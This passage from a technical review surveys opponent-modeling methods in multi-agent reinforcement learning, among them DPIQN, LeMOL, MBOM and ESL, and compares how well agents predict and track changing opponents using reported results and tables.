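Another test came closer to measuring tracking speed. The opponent, which had kept one mode per game during training, now picked a new mode at random every 4 to 10 steps. DPIQN averaged 0.909 and DRPIQN 0.947, which were 5 to 9% below their earlier scores. In two-against-two games with a rule-based teammate, the same change lowered scores more. DRPIQN fell from 0.695 to 0.534 when it modelled both teammate and opponents.

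High scores against such an opponent could mean that the networks recognised each switch within a few steps, or equally that one style of play beat both modes. The second explanation is plausible because the agents played aggressively in most games and beat each mode about 99% of the time. Hong and colleagues did not run the switching test on the plain DQN or count how many steps the agents took to adjust after a switch.

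DPIQN's prediction depends on recent images, and its weights stay fixed after training, so it relies on the opponent's current behaviour resembling something the opponent did during training. In one other experiment, the other player was a teammate learning with a plain DQN. The team with DPIQN averaged a reward of 0.829, compared with 0.529 for two plain DQNs and 0.555 for a team whose controlled player used the labels of Foerster and colleagues. This shows that the model helps while a partner is learning, but the measure is again average reward.

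### Models of an opponent that learns

A network that predicts the next move from recent play will lag behind an opponent whose strategy keeps improving. Two later methods are designed to predict the improvement. Both store a separate policy, so neither is a pure Q-network.

Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) proposed LeMOL in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*. One part of the network summarises each game, and a second part reads the summaries in order and keeps a running representation of how far the opponent's learning has progressed. The network predicts the opponent's next move from this representation and the current game. A Q-function that takes both players' moves as inputs, like a joint-action table, guides the learner's policy.

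LeMOL learns how an opponent improves by training on complete histories of an opponent's learning, from the start of its training until it stopped improving. It allows the opponent's strategy to change, which counting methods do not, but it assumes that the current opponent will learn in much the same way and will update its strategy once per game.

Davies and colleagues tested an agent that models how its opponent learns. The agent played a defender who must keep an attacker away from a target without knowing which of two landmarks is the target. Over 15 runs, modelling the opponent's learning made the agent's predictions more accurate and more stable, and better predictions led to higher rewards. The opponent improved gradually throughout, so the experiment did not measure how long the agent takes to recover from a sudden change.

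MBOM, from Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, works out the opponent's next improvement by simulation. It resembles level-k Q-learning, with imagined games in place of tables:

1. Before play begins, train a policy against varied opponents, and use the record to train a model of the environment that predicts the next state and both players' rewards.
2. Fit a level-0 opponent model to the moves the opponent actually makes.
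3. In the environment model, search for the opponent's best reply to the learner's policy. Adjust the level-0 model towards that reply to get a level-1 model, and repeat for higher levels.
4. Mix the models, giving more weight to those that recently assigned a high probability to the opponent's real moves.

The weights decay over time, unlike the success counts in the type-based version of level-k Q-learning, so a model that used to be right loses its influence. The search looks only a few moves ahead because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of moves.

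In one test, the learner controlled a goalkeeper in a football simulator. The table shows the share of rounds it won against three kinds of shooter. PPO is a standard policy-learning algorithm with no opponent model, and Meta-MAPG trains a policy to adapt in a few learning steps.

| Method | Fixed shooter | Shooter that learns | Shooter that also models the goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
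| Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |

Yu and colleagues also ran MBOM with only its level-0 model, a simple move predictor much like those in DRON and DPIQN. This version did about as well as full MBOM against fixed opponents but worse against the two that learned. Because the rest of the system stayed the same, this is good evidence that predicting an opponent's present behaviour is not enough when the opponent is learning.

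MBOM assumes that the opponent moves towards its best reply. It also needs the opponent's rewards, which it can infer only when the players' interests are exactly opposed or identical. The same requirement limits Nash-Q and level-k learning. The published scores are averages over many opponents, so they reflect both how quickly MBOM recognises an opponent and how well it plays afterwards. In matching pennies, MBOM earned far less than the type-based learner against an opponent that reasoned about it.

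### When does a prediction help?

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) test more carefully than earlier work where the benefit of opponent modeling comes from. Two players gather food on an 11×11 grid, each seeing only the cells around them. A transformer reads the learner's recent observations and estimates the probability that the opponent is heading to each cell. The DQN receives these probabilities as an extra input channel alongside its view of the grid.

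The transformer had to train first on recorded games. When both networks started untrained, the early maps were noise, so the Q-network learned to ignore them and rarely started using them again.

The table shows average scores on the harder of two maps, where the players compete for seven items and equal play would earn 3.5 each. The opponent is the rule-based one used in training. With one-step targets, the network learns from the next reward and a stored value, as in the formula above. With three-step targets, it learns from the sum of the next three rewards and a stored value, which makes training easier here. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map after training.

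| Vision and training | Plain DQN | With opponent map | Map blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees 2 cells, three-step targets | 2.69 | 3.33 | 2.23 |
| Sees 5 cells, three-step targets | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.02 |
| Sees 5 cells, one-step targets | 1.67 | 3.17 | 2.50 |

In the first two rows, blanking out the map removes all of the advantage, so the trained player was relying on the map's predictions. In the third row, more than half of the advantage remains. There the opponent model had mainly helped the Q-network train properly, which is unrelated to tracking changes in the opponent.

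The advantage nearly vanished in the easier training conditions against an opponent that could see everything and headed for the food nearest the learner. This opponent's target depended on the learner's position, which the learner already observed.

The study used only three training runs per condition. The plain DQN did not receive the history from which the transformer makes its map, a weakness the study shares with the DRON test. Every opponent kept to fixed rules throughout each game, so the study did not measure how quickly the agent tracks a change in its opponent.

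Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, returned to DRON's idea of weighting several experts. Different experts predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states and the learner's own future rewards, and a gating network learns which predictions matter in each game. The method matched or beat its rivals in foraging, pursuit, a small poker game and football against six opponents. They explicitly kept the old assumption that each opponent is drawn from a fixed set of policies that do not change over time. They measured returns, including against opponents absent from training.

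Another design addresses opponents that react to the learner's moves. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), the opponent model predicts the other player's response to each move the learner is considering, and the learner adds this prediction to its Q-function. A learner that only counts the opponent's past moves cannot represent these responses.

### Recovery times

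A few studies from 2025 and 2026 do measure tracking speed, though none uses a deep Q-network. *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer to adapt to new partners in the cooking game Overcooked by reading the record of earlier episodes, without changing its weights. It improved within the first 15 episodes with an unfamiliar partner. The paper also measures how many episodes the team needed after a change of partner to earn as much as it would have with the new partner from the start. This is a direct measure of tracking speed, but both partners kept a fixed style.

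*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines three ideas that the tabular methods kept separate. Its poker player starts from a fixed strategy close to equilibrium and departs from it to exploit the opponent, within a limited budget. It compares the opponent's recent actions with its long-run habits and returns to the fixed strategy when the two differ too much.

Hu and colleagues tested it against four kinds of change in the opponent. They count a player as recovered once it has earned more than the fixed strategy for a set number of hands in a row, which can happen well before it finds the best response. In Leduc, a very small version of poker, the player took 78% of the valuable opportunities that came later in a session, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future value of its budget.

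Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, measured regret after an opponent switches behaviour, which is the reward a learner misses by not yet playing well against the new behaviour. Their method, ESL, keeps a small set of typical opponent strategies and revises them slowly, using experience with all opponents. After each move, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which strategy it is facing. ESL keeps its belief in each strategy from falling below a set minimum, so old evidence never rules a strategy out. The doorway learner with two stored models needed a similar limit.

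Across twelve games with three actions per player, ESL had the lowest total regret after switches among the methods tested, including a Bayesian method designed to account for them. These are small matrix games, and the study did not compare ESL with networks pretrained on many opponents.

Shukla and colleagues also proved that an opponent model can predict better before the opponent changes strategy and still lead to worse play afterward. The learner's own moves determine what it sees of the opponent, so a model can fit those observations well while missing a difference that matters only later. LeMOL's gain in prediction accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how it would cope with an opponent that suddenly changed strategy.
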